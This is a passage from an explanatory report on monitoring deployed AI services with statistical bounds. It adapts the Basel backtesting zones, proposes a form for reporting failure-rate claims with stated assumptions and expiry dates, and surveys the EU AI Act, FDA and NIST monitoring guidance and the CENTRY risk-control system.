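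### The Basel zones

Bank supervisors use a bound that a year of data can test. Every day, a bank's model calculates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. The supervisor counts how many times the bank exceeds it over 250 trading days. An accurate model would average 2.5. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for banks, sorts the results into three zones, each with a multiplier for the capital the bank must hold against trading losses.

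| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Chance if the true rate is 1% | Chance if it is 2% | Chance if it is 3% | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 2.00 |

These probabilities come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* and assume independent days. The amber zone exists because no single cut-off reliably separates accurate models from inaccurate ones. Rejecting every model with five or more exceedances would reject 11% of accurate models and still accept 44% of models whose true exceedance rate is twice the stated rate. In the amber zone, the supervisor asks for more information before deciding that the model is wrong.

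The higher multiplier should bring a bank back to 99% coverage. Five exceedances in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and under a normal distribution the 99% quantile is about 1.13 times the 98% quantile. The first step raises the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70, also a factor of about 1.13. The Basel Committee says fat tails were an important consideration in choosing the steps, but a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom would require a factor of 1.30.

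Some of the procedural rules would work well for AI services. If a bank can't calculate the day's loss or its limit, that day counts as an exceedance, so bad days still count when data are missing. Banks must also document and explain every exceedance. They count exceedances once using actual results and once using the results they would have had without that day's trading, and the larger count decides the zone. An AI operator could similarly count failures once as logged and once adjusted to a standard number and mix of tasks.

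Supervisors also test individual trading desks at two levels, 97.5% and 99%. The lower level produces more exceedances and therefore more evidence. A similar test of the invented service would count days above 30 as well as days above 35. The extra count would reveal drift sooner but would provide little information about the tail, as the earlier comparison of distributions showed.

### A form for reporting the claim

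A reader can check a bound only if the report states what the bound covers and assumes. Suppose the invented service ran for 60 days after its reference period, with its configuration unchanged, and never had more than 35 failures in a day. The table shows two ways to report this result.

| Field | Weak wording | Defensible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | We are 99.9% confident that failures will stay below 35 a day. | More than 35 failures will occur on fewer than 5% of days (95% confidence). |
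| Unit | Failures | Tasks that broke failure rule 2, as flagged by detector 3 and confirmed by a person. We estimate missed failures separately. |
| Exposure | Normal traffic | 90,000 to 110,000 tasks a day. Quieter days have a lower limit. |
| Version | Current model | Model A, prompt 14 and the tool list of 1 March 2026, unchanged through 28 June. |
| Reference period | Recent data | 1 March to 29 April 2026, all days included. Test period: 30 April to 28 June. |
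| Method | Three-sigma | Limit: mean of 20 plus three standard deviations of 5. Confidence: exact binomial bound for no exceedances in 60 test days. |
| Assumption about the tail | None stated | None needed for the 5%. We make no claim about how far a bad day could exceed 35, or about what a failure could cost. |
| Assumption about change | None stated | Days are independent, and later customers, attackers and jobs resemble those of the test period. |
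| Expiry date | None | 27 August 2026, or the first change to the model, prompt, tools, detector or failure rule. |
| Action on an alarm | The team will investigate. | Above 35, the duty engineer reads all of that day's failures by the next noon. Above 45, they also restore the previous prompt. |

The defensible claim sounds much worse, although both claims describe the same limit and the same service. The 5% comes from 60 observed days, while the 99.9% relies on a bell curve that nobody has checked that far into the tail. An operator who doesn't want to publish the 5% can report 35 as an alarm limit with no percentage, as Deming advised.

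Even the modest claim is hard to support, because it requires 120 days without a version change, twice the time between the releases of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. An operator who updates more often could use a 30-day reference period and 30 test days, but could then claim only that exceedances occur on fewer than about 10% of days.

It would help to state in advance what result would prove the claim wrong, as Spotorno and colleagues do for each of their main claims about machine monitoring. For the 5% claim, this could be seven or more exceedances in the next 60 days, which would have a probability of about 3% if the true rate were 5%.

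### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer who has the log can vary one choice at a time and see how much the result changes. The easiest test is to remove the largest observation. If the highest day in the reference period had 32 failures, removing it only lowers the limit from 35 to about 34. The earlier extreme value fit is much more sensitive. If its 100 losses are spread as the fit predicts, removing the largest lowers ξ from 0.5 to about 0.4 and the loss exceeded once a year from $24,700 to roughly $16,000. The reviewer shouldn't adopt the lower figure, since the largest loss really happened, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on one event.

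Next, the reviewer can recalculate the result with other thresholds and windows. Raising the loss threshold from $1,000 to $2,000 leaves only about 25 losses, and chance alone would typically move ξ by about 0.26. A change smaller than that is no cause for concern, but it doesn't confirm the original threshold. The reviewer should ask for the results at every threshold the operator tried, in case the operator reported only the most favourable result.

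The reviewer can check the daily limit by computing it separately for each half of the reference period. Even in a stable record, limits from two 30-day halves typically differ by about three failures. In the earlier record where a new model raised the mean from 16 to 24, the first half gives a limit of 28 and the second gives about 39. Splitting the log by version would show the same gap and identify its likely cause. Splitting by customer and platform also helps, because a fault that badly affects a few users may barely change the total.

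The last check is to add one severe event that hasn't happened but plausibly could. The event should come from a known mechanism, such as a tool fault that reaches every customer or an incident at a similar service. If the reviewer adds a $100 million loss to the invented log, the average harm rises from 17 cents per task to almost $17, so any claim based on that average depends on assuming such a loss can't happen. If the service enforces a cap of $10,000 per task, the worst event the reviewer can add to the capped losses is another $10,000 loss, which raises the empirical Bernstein bound only from 2.3 cents to 2.6. The bound now depends mainly on whether the cap works, so the reviewer should spend the remaining time testing the cap.

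### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, included a plan for monitoring after deployment. The figure covers only plans, so it doesn't show how many tools are monitored in practice, or how well.

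Dolin and colleagues want monitoring to have explicit error rates, assumptions fixed in advance and reproducible results. They propose one set of tests for changes in the data and another for whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ, which the user should set based on what matters clinically. They say FDA guidance already emphasises statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance, but they mention no required confidence level. Their proposal covers models that predict outcomes such as diagnoses and excludes language models. The tests also assume that data within each period are independent and come from a fixed distribution, which clustered failures would violate.

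Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and review experience from use, so that they notice when something needs correcting. Under the original text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, a monitoring plan is part of the system's technical documentation, and the European Commission had to produce a template for the plan by 2 February 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The Commission now has to publish guidance on the plan, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

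The Omnibus also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. However, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the monitoring duty as applying since 2 August 2026 to products in Section A of Annex I, so providers of those products should check the legal text before relying on the later date. The invented booking service probably falls outside both annexes. Article 72 doesn't require any provider to state a confidence level.

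*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March, describes problems with monitoring but sets no requirements. It drew on three workshops and 87 papers, and found no trusted standards for monitoring methods. One workshop participant described the measurement of uncertainty in monitoring as "underappreciated, in fact, ignored", and another found it unclear what anyone plans to do after detecting an anomaly. These anonymous remarks don't show how common the problems are, but they concern the parts of the form that the weak wording leaves vague. Like the AI Act, the report prescribes no confidence level. Of the rules and guidance discussed here, only the Basel standards set one and specify how to test it.

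*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes connecting a risk estimate directly to an action. Its system predicts how an AI service will interact with its environment and measures how far the actual behaviour differs from the prediction. It uses the differences to infer hidden risk levels for the service's datasets, hardware and models, then changes how the service uses each of them to keep the estimated risk within a budget. If failures at the invented service rose and the system attributed the rise to the model, it could restrict the model's use without waiting for the duty engineer.

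Banerjee and Raju prove limits on false alarms, detection delay and total risk, but only under stated assumptions, and they demonstrate CENTRY on an illustrative example. They define risk as expected harm, which is infinite if ξ is 1 or more. CENTRY observes behaviour, not harm, so a mistaken $1 million payment that resembled ordinary payments might cause little surprise. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal which component is responsible, so CENTRY could restrict the wrong one. Whenever CENTRY changes the service's model or data, any bound the operator calculated for the previous configuration is no longer valid.
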